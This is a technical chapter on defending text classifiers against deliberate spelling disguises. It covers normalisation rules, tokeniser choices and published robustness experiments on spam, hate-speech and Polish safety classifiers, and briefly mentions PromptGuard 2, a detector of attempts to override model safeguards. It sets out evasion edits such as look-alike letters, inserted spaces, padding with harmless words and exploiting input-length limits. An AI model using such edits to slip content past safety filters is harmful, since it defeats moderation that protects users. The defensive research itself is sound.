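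| Join single characters | Your pr111ze of $1,500 is at shop4all.example |
| Protect spans | Your pr111ze of [amount] is at [address] |
| Map digits to letters | Your priiize of [amount] is at [address] |
| Collapse repeats | Your prize of [amount] is at [address] |
| Restore spans | Your prize of $1,500 is at shop4all.example |

The front end should join split words before it protects numbers. Otherwise it would treat each lone 1 in the first row as a number and leave the word in pieces. Joining should skip runs that contain only digits, so that "rooms 4 5 6" doesn't become "rooms 456". Collapsing comes after mapping because the repeated letters don't appear until the digits have become letters.

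Protecting addresses from repair leaves any disguised words inside them unrepaired, so a filter that relies on the wording of addresses must check addresses separately.

### The Baszta experiment

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested a clean-up step on a Polish safety classifier. The classifier, built on the Polish language model HerBERT, checks separately for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. It had detected hate in only 41% of hateful test sentences with added spaces, which was one reason for trying repair. The clean-up step, which needs no training, replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, rejoins spaced letters, collapses repeated letters and turns digits back into letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

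The test used 520 prompts from Gadzi Język, a Polish collection of harmful requests. Górski and colleagues measured performance with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms:

F1 = 2 · hits / (2 · hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro F1, the plain average of the five categories' F1 scores, was 0.496 on the unedited prompts. The flip rate covers 2,600 yes-or-no decisions, five for each prompt.

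| Edit | Macro F1, no clean-up | Macro F1, clean-up | Flip rate, no clean-up | Flip rate, clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Several edits combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
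| Mean | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

On average, the clean-up recovered about three quarters of the lost macro F1 and prevented two thirds of the flips. It fully reversed the look-alike letter substitutions. The accent row doesn't change because Górski and colleagues chose not to restore accents, and the classifier still performed fairly well without them. Combined edits remained the hardest to repair, probably because one edit can stop the rule for another from matching.

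Repeated letters and inserted spaces did the most damage of the single edits. Górski and colleagues had edited the classifier's training examples to include look-alikes, digits for letters and missing accents, but not repeated letters or inserted spaces. The rules therefore helped most with those last two edits.

The flip rates are more reliable than the F1 scores because only four of the 520 prompts count as vulgar, yet that category makes up a fifth of macro F1. If the classifier found three of the four instead of all four, with no false alarms in either case, macro F1 would fall by almost 0.03, more than the whole effect of look-alike letters.

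A larger gap is that the prompts include no safe text, and 505 of the 520 involve crime. The experiment therefore can't measure how often the rules would turn a harmless price or product code into something suspicious. Thresholds fitted only to these prompts flagged every safe text, so Górski and colleagues used thresholds from a more balanced collection. The perfect score on look-alikes does suggest that the other rules left these particular prompts unharmed, because once the letters were restored, those rules ran on what was in effect the original text.

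Górski and colleagues call the test "a partly closed loop" because their rules reverse edits that the team itself generated. The clean-up handled those edits in the test, but a sender who saw it working could switch to different ones.

### Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer

*Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a normaliser built at Meta and tested with edits from AugLy, a general library for altering text. The normaliser splits a message at spaces and counts the punctuation marks inside each word. If the count exceeds a threshold and the word doesn't look like a web address, it replaces the marks with spaces and joins the single characters that remain. It also maps decorative fonts and look-alike letters to ordinary ones, and restores censored words from a list of toxic terms by matching the first letter, the last letter and the length. If "prize"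 were on the list, "p***e" would become "prize" even when the writer meant "phone", so the list has to be short.

Bitton and colleagues tested five hate-speech classifiers, all of them already trained on examples that people had written to fool earlier versions. These are the average scores of the five on a test set of 4,120 texts:

| Edit | Without normaliser | With normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 74.2 |
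| Zero-width characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 55.5 | 73.5 |
| Inserted punctuation | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Inserted spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| Split words | 57.2 | 57.5 |

The normaliser reversed nearly all the damage from single-character replacements and invisible characters. It had no rules for the last three rows, so those scores barely moved. It had a rule for inserted spaces but recovered only about 13% of the loss they caused, and one classifier did slightly worse with it. Bitton and colleagues suggest that it didn't remove every inserted space. In the Baszta test, where the same people wrote the edits and the rules, clean-up recovered most of the loss from spacing.

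The first row partly fills the gap in the Baszta test, because this set includes harmless text and the normaliser didn't change the scores on unedited messages. But the normaliser doesn't map digits to letters or collapse repeated letters, which are the rules most likely to damage ordinary writing.

Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists to write 98 disguised texts. In the second half of the session, the specialists could read the normaliser's code and look for ways around it. On their texts, the normaliser raised the average score only from 39.5 to 41.3. Many specialists used typos or symbols that resemble letters, and some repeated letters or replaced words with emoji.

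### Embeddings that keep variants together

Bhalerao and colleagues combined rules with a way to represent misspelled words without correcting them. Their method, Continuous Word2Vec, describes any string by its similarity to each of about 385 reference words with very different spellings. The similarity is the length of the shorter word divided by the Levenshtein distance, or twice the length if the two words are identical. With "price", "table" and "garden" as the reference words, "prize" has the values 5, 1.25 and 1, and "pr1ze" has 2.5, 1.25 and 1. Only the first value changes, and with hundreds of mostly dissimilar reference words the typical change is small.

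A small neural network then learns to predict a word's neighbours from these values, as in Word2Vec, an older method for learning embeddings from context. The resulting embeddings reflect both spelling and meaning, and every string gets one, so there is no unknown token. But different words with similar spellings also get similar embeddings. Bhalerao and colleagues expect "probable" and "provable" to get the same spelling values, and count 26 dictionary words one letter away from "like".

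The embeddings were tested on Facebook posts whose writers beg for likes or comments. The figures are AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen post of this kind scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. FastText, the main comparison, builds embeddings from short runs of letters.

| Classifier | Ordinary posts | Edited posts |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous Word2Vec with rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |
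| FastText without rules | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| FastText with rules | 0.763 | 0.723 |
| BERT without rules | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT with rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |

Continuous Word2Vec's score fell the least, but FastText with the same rules scored higher on edited posts than Continuous Word2Vec did on ordinary ones. The paper's summary compares Continuous Word2Vec with the rules, which fell from 0.70 to 0.67, to FastText without them, which fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adding the rules to FastText removes most of its loss. The rules also helped FastText more than training on edited posts, which left it at 0.649.

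Later systems relied more on trained models. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) trained transformers to recognise disguised words. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes Meta's PromptGuard 2, a classifier that detects attempts to make a language model ignore its safeguards. Its developers changed the tokeniser to resist broken-up tokens and manipulated spaces.

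### Fixed rules or a learned repair model

Rules run quickly and are easy to change. Meta's normaliser processed about 77 texts a second on an ordinary server processor, and Mady and colleagues report negligible overhead for their character clean-up. When a new disguise appears, a developer can write and test one more function instead of collecting examples and retraining a model. But Bitton and colleagues had to leave out any rule that required knowledge of words, because it would have been too slow for their service. The word-list checks described above therefore add processing time, although looking up a word takes much less computing than running a language model.

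A learned model can use context to choose between "fail" and "fall". *MultiLexNorm++* (Buaphet, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared learned models with a simple replacement table on informal social media text in 17 language settings. It scored each system by error reduction rate, which is the number of words repaired minus the number wrongly changed, divided by the number that needed repair. A system that repairs 60 of 100 such words and damages 10 others scores 50%. The table, which held the most frequent replacements in the training data, scored 38.3% on average. ByT5, a language model that reads text as bytes, scored 53.6% after the researchers trained it for this task, and a system built around GPT-4o scored 53.5%.

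The advantage varied greatly by language. In English the table scored 64.9% and ByT5 70.4%, so looking words up provided most of the benefit. In Korean the table scored 6.4%, while ByT5 and the GPT-4o system scored below zero, meaning they damaged more words than they repaired. These texts contain more slang and abbreviations than deliberate disguise, so the results are weak evidence of how well the systems would repair spellings such as "pr1ze".

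*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) compared how well people and models restored disguised Korean sentences. Native speakers scored 82.1 out of 100 for matching short runs of characters, GPT-4.1 scored 52.6 after seeing five examples, and a smaller model trained on the task scored 36.3. GPT-4.1 is several generations old, so current models may have narrowed the gap. A learned corrector's performance can depend on the kind of error it trained on. Le and colleagues found that one such corrector reduced the success of artificial misspellings by 14.7 percentage points, but reduced the success of variants collected from real comments by only 7.5.

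Rules make the same mistake every time, so a developer can find it and add an exception. Language models are less predictable. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026), the best model modernised the spelling of early English texts with 98% accuracy, but changed "Iuppyter" to "Jupiter" despite instructions to leave names alone. Another model was only 32% accurate, partly because it often returned labels such as "normalization" instead of the corrected word. A mail filter that used such a model to repair text would lose the words replaced by labels.

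Combining a table of common repairs with a language model works better than using the model alone. In the system that Buaphet and colleagues built, a small model first marks the words that need repair, the table handles the common ones, and a large language model repairs the rest. Adding the table raised GPT-4o's score from 49.1% to 53.5% and that of Llama 3.3, a weaker open model, from 32.4% to 46.2%. Marking words first cut the text sent to and from the large model by 95%, reducing the cost of the whole multilingual test to about $9.30. A spam filter could divide the work similarly, using rules for "p r i z e" and "priiize" and a learned model for the few strings with more than one plausible reading, such as "fa1l".

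## Choosing words, subwords, characters or bytes

The repair rules turn "pr1ze" back into "prize", but they don't repair "prjze", which contains only ordinary letters and no odd spacing. When a damaged word gets past the earlier steps, the tokeniser determines how much of it the classifier can still use. Shorter units preserve more of the word, but they make the input longer and leave the classifier more to learn.

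### Words and character n-grams

To build a word list, a developer splits the training text at spaces and punctuation, counts the words and keeps the most frequent ones, perhaps 50,000. "Prjze" isn't on the list, so the example spam filter doesn't add the weight of 1.6 for "prize" and misses the message, as it did with "pr1ze".

Character n-grams are overlapping runs of n characters. In this comparison, # marks the beginning and end of the word:

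| Length | "prize" | "prjze" | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | #p, pr, ri, iz, ze, e# | #p, pr, rj, jz, ze, e# | 4 of 6 |
| 3 | #pr, pri, riz, ize, ze# | #pr, prj, rjz, jze, ze# | 2 of 5 |
| 4 | #pri, priz, rize, ize# | #prj, prjz, rjze, jze# | 0 of 4 |

Replacing one character changes at most n of a message's character n-grams, so most of the message stays intact. For example, "claim your free prize now!" contains 24 three-character n-grams, and 21 of them survive. But the three that change are in the word that matters most. Long words keep a larger share of their n-grams than short ones. Counting the space on each side, "subscription" keeps 9 of its 12 after a change in the middle.

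The number of character runs that survive also depends on the kind of edit. Swapping two letters to get "przie" leaves only one of the five three-character runs in "prize", while adding a space to get "pri ze" leaves three, because a space breaks only the runs that cross it.

If the example filter used three-character runs for this word and spread the weight of 1.6 evenly over the five, "Prjze" would keep two of them, "#pr" and "ze#", worth 0.64. Then z would be 0.54 and the score 0.63, so the filter would still flag the message. This estimate is optimistic, because "#pr" also begins "press" and "project" and would probably get less weight than "riz".

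The main drawback of using runs of characters as features is how many there are. With 26 letters and a boundary mark, there are 19,683 possible runs of three characters and about 14 million of five. Most never occur, but many of those that do are too rare for the classifier to learn a reliable weight for them.

### Three ways to build a subword vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding, or BPE, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair. Take a tiny training text that contains "prize" 6 times, "size" 5 times, "price" 4 times and "maze" twice:

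| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | "prize" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | p · r · i · z · e |
| 1 | z + e | 13 | p · r · i · ze |
| 2 | i + ze | 11 | p · r · ize |
| 3 | p + r | 10 | pr · ize |
| 4 | pr + ize | 6 | prize |

A real tokeniser continues for tens of thousands of steps. To cut new text, it splits each word into characters and applies the same merges in the same order. "Prjze" becomes "pr", "j" and "ze", because steps 2 and 4 need an "i", which the misspelling lacks. "Przie" splits further, into "pr", "z", "i" and "e".

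WordPiece, which BERT uses, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it chooses the merger that most increases the probability of the training text. A common version of the rule divides the count of a pair by the counts of its two parts:

score = count(pair) / (count(first part) × count(second part))

In the tiny text, "z" and "e" score 13 / (13 × 17), or 0.06, while "m" and "a" score 2 / (2 × 2), or 0.5. WordPiece would merge "ma" first because those two letters never occur apart. To split a new word, BERT's tokeniser takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches its beginning, then the longest that matches what follows, and so on.

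Unigram works in the opposite direction, starting with a very large set of candidate pieces. It gives each piece a probability and repeatedly drops the pieces whose removal least reduces the probability of the training text. It then splits a word into the pieces whose probabilities have the highest product. If "prize" has a probability of 0.001, "pr" 0.02 and "ize" 0.01 (invented figures), the tokeniser keeps the word whole, because the product for the two pieces is only 0.0002. After the edit, "prize" and "ize" no longer match, and the tokeniser has to use a much less probable combination.

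The three methods break up misspelled words in different places. *TokSuite* lists how existing tokenisers cut "doctor" and the typo "doctro":

| Tokeniser | "doctor" | "doctro" |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT (WordPiece) | doctor | doc · tro |
| GPT-4o (BPE) | doctor | doct · ro |
| Llama 3.2 (BPE) | doctor | do · ct · ro |
| Comma (BPE) | do · ctor | doc · tro |
| ByT5 (bytes) | d · o · c · t · o · r | d · o · c · t · r · o |

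None of the four subword tokenisers keeps the word as a single token. Llama 3.2 splits it into three pieces, one of which is "do", a common verb unrelated to medicine.

A byte tokeniser works like a character tokeniser, but its units are the bytes used to store the text. In UTF-8, the usual storage format, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and most Chinese characters three. ByT5 needs only 259 tokens, which cover every possible byte and a few special markers. "Prize" is five bytes long, but replacing its "i" with a Cyrillic "і" makes it six, and adding a hidden zero-width space to the original word makes it eight. Cleaning up characters before the text reaches a byte model is therefore still useful.

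### Seven hate-speech models from 2018

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) rebuilt seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research for *All You Need is "Love"*, an early comparison of word and character features under attack. Two of the classifiers counted sequences of one to five characters. The other five used words, either as counts or as embeddings in a neural network. All seven lowercased the text and removed punctuation.

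On clean text, the choice of unit made little difference. Gröndahl and colleagues trained two character models and two word-based networks on each of four datasets, one of Wikipedia comments and three of tweets. The models' macro F1, averaged over the four datasets, ranged from 0.77 to 0.80. On one set of tweets, a word-based network scored 0.70 and both character models scored 0.63, but the character models did better on another set.

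The researchers then edited the hateful test texts by swapping two inner letters in longer words, replacing letters with digits, splitting words with a space, removing all spaces, or appending 10 to 50 common English words. The figures are F1 scores on the hate class, and A, B and C are the three sets of tweets.

| Model and training data | Unedited | Swapped letters | Digits for letters | Added spaces | No spaces | Added words |
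|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character counts, logistic regression, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Character counts, neural network, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Word counts, logistic regression, tweets A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Word embeddings, convolutional and recurrent, tweets A | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
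| Word embeddings, convolutional and recurrent, tweets B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Word embeddings, recurrent, tweets B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Word embeddings, convolutional and recurrent, tweets C | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Replacing letters with digits made the word models nearly useless, while the character models kept about four fifths of their score. Adding spaces didn't affect the character models. Removing all the spaces turns a comment into a single unknown token for a word model, so the model's output no longer depends on the comment's content.

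Less of this difference is due to the unit than it appears from the table, because the character models were trained on Wikipedia comments and the word models on tweets. The comments averaged 84 words and the tweets about 20, so the character models had more text per example. Training data can also have a large effect on scores. With added spaces, the convolutional and recurrent network scored 0.43, 0.08 or 0.04 depending on which tweets it was trained on. The word models' collapse when spaces are removed is better evidence of the unit's effect, because the word tokeniser causes it whatever the training data.

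Character models also allow a defence that word models can't use, because word tokenisers need spaces to find the words. Gröndahl and colleagues removed every space from the training and test texts, so that adding or removing spaces could no longer change the input. The two character models then scored 0.74 and 0.72, at most 0.03 below their original result. In the terms of *Robust Encodings*, this gives perfect stability against spacing edits with a small loss of fidelity.

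### Why added words hurt both kinds of model

Appending common words lowered the character models' scores more than any other edit in the table, to 0.48 and 0.50. As with "thanks" and "meeting" in the example filter, the added words count as evidence for the harmless class, whether the model splits the text into words or n-grams. If the features measure shares of the text instead of counts, the original words also lose influence. Adding 30 words to a 20-word comment cuts each original word's share to 40% of what it was.

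The word-count model trained on tweets A fell only from 0.50 to 0.48. It had three classes, and most of its training tweets were offensive but not hateful. Common words don't suggest that a tweet is offensive, so they did little to move a hateful tweet into that class. The effect of padding therefore depends on what the classifier has learned to associate with the added words.

Gröndahl and colleagues point out that a comment with a hateful sentence in it is hateful, however friendly the rest is. A classifier that adds up evidence over the whole text doesn't account for this. Training on padded examples brought the character models' scores back to 0.68 and 0.72.

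Another option, which the paper didn't test, is to score overlapping stretches of a message separately and use the highest score. Long harmless messages would then be more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each stretch had a 1% chance of triggering one and the stretches were independent, a message with ten stretches would have a chance of almost 10%, so the operator would have to raise the threshold.

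### How far one edit moves the token sequence

Tao and colleagues measured how much different edits change the tokens, using the Levenshtein distance between the token sequences before and after the edit, divided by the number of tokens in the clean text. With WordPiece, replacing 10% of the characters gave a distance of 0.72 and deleting 10% of the words gave 0.09. Across the other four tokenisers, character edits gave 0.66 to 0.86 and word deletions gave 0.09 to 0.11.

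The comparison damages equal shares of characters and words, so it involves many more character edits than word deletions. Replacing one character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, and deleting one word changed 1.0 to 1.7. One character edit therefore disturbs the sequence perhaps two or three times as much as one word deletion, a much smaller ratio than 0.72 to 0.09.

Tao and colleagues tested whether smaller units help by giving CANINE, a character-level transformer, the same further training as three subword models, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The task was to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% of characters replaced, CANINE kept 70% of its clean performance, while the subword models kept 49% to 55%. With 10% of words deleted, all four kept between 85% and 90%. CANINE's advantage appeared only with character edits, which change how a subword tokeniser splits words, and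 this supports the view that tokenisation explains the difference. However, the models also differ in design and pretraining. The edits were also random, and a sender who chose which letters to change could do more damage to any of the models.

### Fourteen models with different tokenisers

*TokSuite* isolates the effect of the tokeniser more cleanly. It trained 14 language models, each with about a billion parameters, that differed only in their tokeniser. The models had the same architecture and saw the same documents in the same order, and any token that two vocabularies shared started with the same embedding.

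The test consists of simple multiple-choice questions, such as one about the capital of France, and edited versions that native speakers wrote in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. It has about 5,000 examples, including some on arithmetic and science. The measure is the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 0.25. "English noise" includes typos, missing letters and spaces, and scanning errors.

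| Tokeniser | Clean accuracy | Tokens per English word | Drop, English noise | Drop, decorative Unicode | Mean drop, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (bytes) | 0.80 | 4.40 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| TokenMonster | 0.76 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o (BPE) | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Multilingual BERT (WordPiece) | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| XGLM (Unigram) | 0.86 | 1.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
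| Mean of all 14 | 0.84 | 1.52 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The byte model was only about average on English noise. Its drop was 0.06 on ordinary spelling mistakes, against an average of 0.14, and 0.17 on typos, against an average of 0.15. Such small differences mean little because the English part has only about 28 examples for each type of edit, so one more wrong answer can change a result by almost 0.04. Still, the results don't suggest that bytes solve the problem. A typo leaves the byte sequence nearly unchanged, but the model still has to learn that the two sequences mean the same thing.

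TokenMonster had the smallest mean drop, although its vocabulary has only 32,000 tokens and comes entirely from English text. *TokSuite* suggests that its consistency may help. Many tokenisers have different tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, and Gemma 2 also has separate tokens for "Hello". TokenMonster unifies such variants, so the model learns one representation from all of them.

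A small relative drop doesn't guarantee good accuracy on edited text, though. Multiplying clean accuracy by the share that remains after editing gives roughly 0.63 for TokenMonster, 0.62 for ByT5, 0.65 for GPT-4o's tokeniser and 0.67 for XGLM's. These figures are approximate because the averages weight languages and topics differently, but they show that the more robust tokenisers' lower clean accuracy mostly cancelled out their advantage.

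Normalisation accounts for the largest difference in the table. Decorative Unicode characters reduced the average model's accuracy by more than half, but reduced XGLM's by 11%, because its tokeniser applies NFKC first. A developer can add that step before any tokeniser.

Larger models were not much more robust. With the Llama 3.2 tokeniser, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had mean drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. Some edits also cause errors without splitting a word into more tokens. Changing "week" to "weak", both single tokens, in a question about the number of days in a week made 6 of the 14 models answer wrongly.

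These were language models choosing among answers, and a classifier trained for one task may react differently. Every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, but this amounted to only 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5, the byte model, compared with 477 for XGLM. The smaller amount of text may explain part of ByT5's lower accuracy on clean text. When the researchers gave four of the models equal amounts of text, the pattern of robustness stayed the same.

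### Different cuts, same letters

A subword vocabulary usually allows many ways to cut the same word. "Prize" could be one token, "pr" and "ize", or five single letters. A tokeniser normally produces only one of these, the canonical tokenisation, so the others rarely or never appear in a model's training data. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three instruction-tuned models (models trained further to follow requests) on 20 standard tests with the words cut at random or into single characters. The figures show how much of their normal performance the models kept.

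| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Qwen's results are impressive, but this ability varies across the three models. On one set of school science questions, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% when it received the text as single characters. For all three models, performance fell more on multiple-choice tests, which are closest to classification, than on tests with free answers.

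Even Qwen's result doesn't show that a model can withstand misspellings, because Zheng and colleagues tested only unfamiliar cuts of correctly spelled words. However "prize" is cut, its tokens together still spell the word. A typo such as "prjze" usually leads to unfamiliar cuts too, but it also gets a letter wrong, so the model has to infer which word the sender meant. The sender of an email also can't choose the cuts directly, because the filter's own tokeniser makes them.

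The experiment shows that large language models encode a good deal about how their tokens are spelled. When the input was split into single characters, Llama's accuracy at counting letters in words rose from 66.5% to 73.5%. Given enough context, a classifier built on such a model might therefore recognise "pr", "j" and "ze" as a misspelling of "prize".

Zheng and colleagues attributed models' ability to answer sensibly when text is split into unusual tokens to instruction tuning. Models without it produced garbled, oddly spelled text, apparently because they treated the prompt as misspelled and continued in the same style. Even so, their output often showed that they had understood the question. A classifier only has to choose a class, so it may depend less on instruction tuning.

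### Training on random cuts

If unfamiliar splits are part of the problem, a developer can make them familiar during training. BPE-dropout does this by randomly skipping some mergers each time a text comes up. With the four mergers above, skipping the last one gives "pr" and "ize", and skipping the second gives "pr", "i" and "ze". The second split shares two of its three tokens with "prjze", so a model trained on it may be better at recognising the misspelling.

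The share of merges that BPE-dropout should skip is hard to set. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), Steger, Li and colleagues applied the method to a 15-word sentence. Skipping 10% of merges added 0.75 cuts on average, and skipping 50% added 22. They preferred methods that let the developer set the number of cuts directly. One of these, StochasTok, repeatedly picks a token at random and splits it into two smaller tokens from the vocabulary. It can't produce every possible way to divide a word. If the vocabulary contains "re", "vol" and "ution" but neither "revol" nor "volution", StochasTok can't split "revolution" into those three pieces. The researchers therefore added methods that choose among all possible ways to divide the text with equal probability.

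Researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". After ordinary fine-tuning, the model was 94.0% accurate with normal tokens but lost 29.8 points when the words in the question were cut at random. Fine-tuning with a few StochasTok cuts reduced the loss to 11.7 points, and more cuts reduced it to 0.5. Neither lowered accuracy with normal tokens. When the researchers searched for the cuts that lowered accuracy most, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 6.1%, while a model trained with equally probable cuts still reached 69.6%.

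Random cuts don't slow down the finished classifier, which uses its normal tokeniser. Training takes somewhat longer because the extra cuts lengthen the texts.

These gains are again on unchanged text that is tokenised differently. To test changed characters, Steger and colleagues ran the *TokSuite* questions on a very small, 50-million-parameter model, using normal tokenisation. Pretraining with random cuts lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%. Accuracy rose from 29.3% to 41.5% on keyboard typos but fell from 58.5% to 41.5% on contractions. These percentages are consistent with a set of 41 questions, so the gain on typos would be five questions and the loss on contractions seven. The model's accuracy was also not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. Random cuts are easy enough to try in fine-tuning, but there is no good evidence yet that they make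 a classifier resistant to misspellings.

### What characters and bytes cost

ByT5 uses 4.40 tokens for an average English word and GPT-4o's tokeniser uses 1.24, so the same message is about 3.5 times as long when split into bytes. A standard transformer compares every token with every other, so it makes about 12.6 times as many comparisons on the byte version, while the rest of its work grows 3.5-fold. The rest of the work matters more for short comments, but the comparisons become important for long emails.

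Many classifiers also have a maximum input length. BERT accepts 512 tokens, or about 445 English words at the multilingual tokeniser's average of 1.15 tokens per word. A byte model with the same limit would cut a message off before word 120, so a spammer could evade it by putting the offer after a long harmless opening. The operator could split long messages, but would then have to run the model on each part.

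A byte vocabulary needs less memory for embeddings, which partly makes up for the longer sequences. If each token has an embedding of 768 numbers, a vocabulary of 110,000 tokens needs about 84 million learned values, while ByT5's 259 tokens need about 200,000. A designer can use the difference to add more layers. Some newer models also shorten the sequence by grouping bytes into longer units as they process them. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* describes one such model, which builds its words from bytes.

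### Spelling-aware word vectors

A classifier can also keep one unit per word but compute each word's embedding from its characters. *RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system from Google that does this. The system encodes a word's characters as numbers, and a small neural network turns them into an embedding of 256 values. Because the network accepts any spelling, the system doesn't need a vocabulary.

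Training on pairs moves the network's embeddings of a word and its misspelled versions closer together, so that "prjze" ends up near "prize". Bursztein and colleagues report that classifiers using RETVec are competitive with those using other embeddings and significantly more resistant to typos and deliberate character edits. The input sequence is as short as with a word tokeniser, but the small network has to run for each word. A filter could avoid most of that work by storing the results for common words.

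As with Continuous Word2Vec, different words with similar spellings, such as "price" and "prize", can have similar embeddings. Embedding each word also requires knowing where it ends, so "pri ze" would produce two embeddings unless an earlier step had joined the pieces.

### Reading text as an image

For a visual model, software draws the message as a picture and cuts it into small squares, which a neural network processes much as a transformer processes tokens. The model doesn't use code points, so a Cyrillic "a" looks the same as a Latin one if the font draws them alike, and a zero-width character leaves no trace. A digit 1 in place of an "i" changes only a few pixels. Added spaces and missing letters are harder to handle because they shift everything after them and change what falls into each square.

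The results in *SinoGlyphBench* were also mixed. Pictures helped with Chinese characters built from foreign parts, but not with characters that were only split. Drawing the text also adds work for every message and discards information that may be useful, such as a hidden character inside an English word, which a mail filter could treat as a warning sign.

### Matching the unit to the classifier

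A filter based on counts can use both words and characters as features, so there is little reason to choose between them. The word "prize" then has its own weight, and its character sequences still provide some evidence after an edit. Such a model remains fast even with several hundred thousand features. Word and character models were about equally accurate on clean text in 2018, so the main thing to check is whether the extra features raise the false positive rate on words that share letters with suspicious ones.

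Changing a pretrained transformer's tokeniser means changing the model, because its embeddings were learned for the old tokens. For English messages of ordinary length, it is usually better to keep a good subword model and clean its input. A character or byte model is more attractive for short comments with many misspellings, where the longer sequences add little computation and one misspelled word may provide most of the evidence. Developers should compare models by their accuracy on edited text rather than by how much accuracy the edits remove, because a model with a smaller drop can still be less accurate if it started lower.

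## Handling rare and unknown words

The developer of a word tokeniser sets a frequency cut-off, such as five occurrences in the training text, and the tokeniser replaces every rarer word with the unknown token. Even well-spelled text contains many such words. Pruthi and colleagues tested their typo corrector on film reviews, and 5.25% of the words in the test reviews never appeared in the training reviews.

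### Why rare words share one token

A classifier can't learn a reliable weight from one or two examples. Suppose half the training messages are spam and a certain surname has nothing to do with spam. If the surname appears in two messages, there is a 1 in 4 chance that both are spam, in which case the classifier will count the name as evidence of spam. If it appears in 20 messages, the chance that all 20 are spam is about one in a million. Among 20,000 irrelevant words that each appear in two messages, about 5,000 would look like signs of spam by accident, and another 5,000 like signs of harmless mail.

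The cut-off avoids this by giving all rare words one shared weight, which the classifier learns from thousands of examples. The tokeniser must also replace rare words with the unknown token in the training text. Otherwise the token would never occur there, and the classifier could not learn a weight for it.

A high cut-off also discards rare but informative words, such as the name of a drug that few spammers sell. It usually keeps common disguises, so only unusual ones are replaced by the unknown token. If "fr33" occurs in hundreds of training messages, for example, it has its own entry, probably with a higher weight than "free", because legitimate senders hardly ever write it.

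### A message that loses its strongest word

Suppose the example spam filter receives "Verify your account to avoid suspension", and then the same message with two letters of "suspension" swapped. If rare words make up 4% of the words in spam and 3% of those in harmless mail, a simple count model would give the unknown token a weight of about ln(4/3), or 0.3. These percentages and the filter's other weights are invented.

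| Last word | verify | your | account | to | avoid | Last word's weight | Bias | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| suspension | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
| suspensoin | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −3.0 | −0.4 | 0.40 |

The misspelling replaces the strongest evidence in the message with the average evidence of all rare words, so the message gets through. Raising the unknown token's weight to 0.7 would be barely enough to catch it, but every unfamiliar name in ordinary mail would then count as strong evidence too. For example, three rare surnames would raise a harmless message's z from −1.5 to 0.6, a score of 0.65, and the filter would flag it.

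### What subword models have instead

Subword tokenisers rarely produce unknown tokens, because they can build almost any word from smaller pieces. Byte-level tokenisers never need them. BERT's tokeniser, however, replaces a whole word with an unknown token if even one of its characters is missing from the vocabulary. Text cleaning that doesn't match the vocabulary can have the same effect. Usually, though, the model receives a rare word as fragments and has to infer the word from them.

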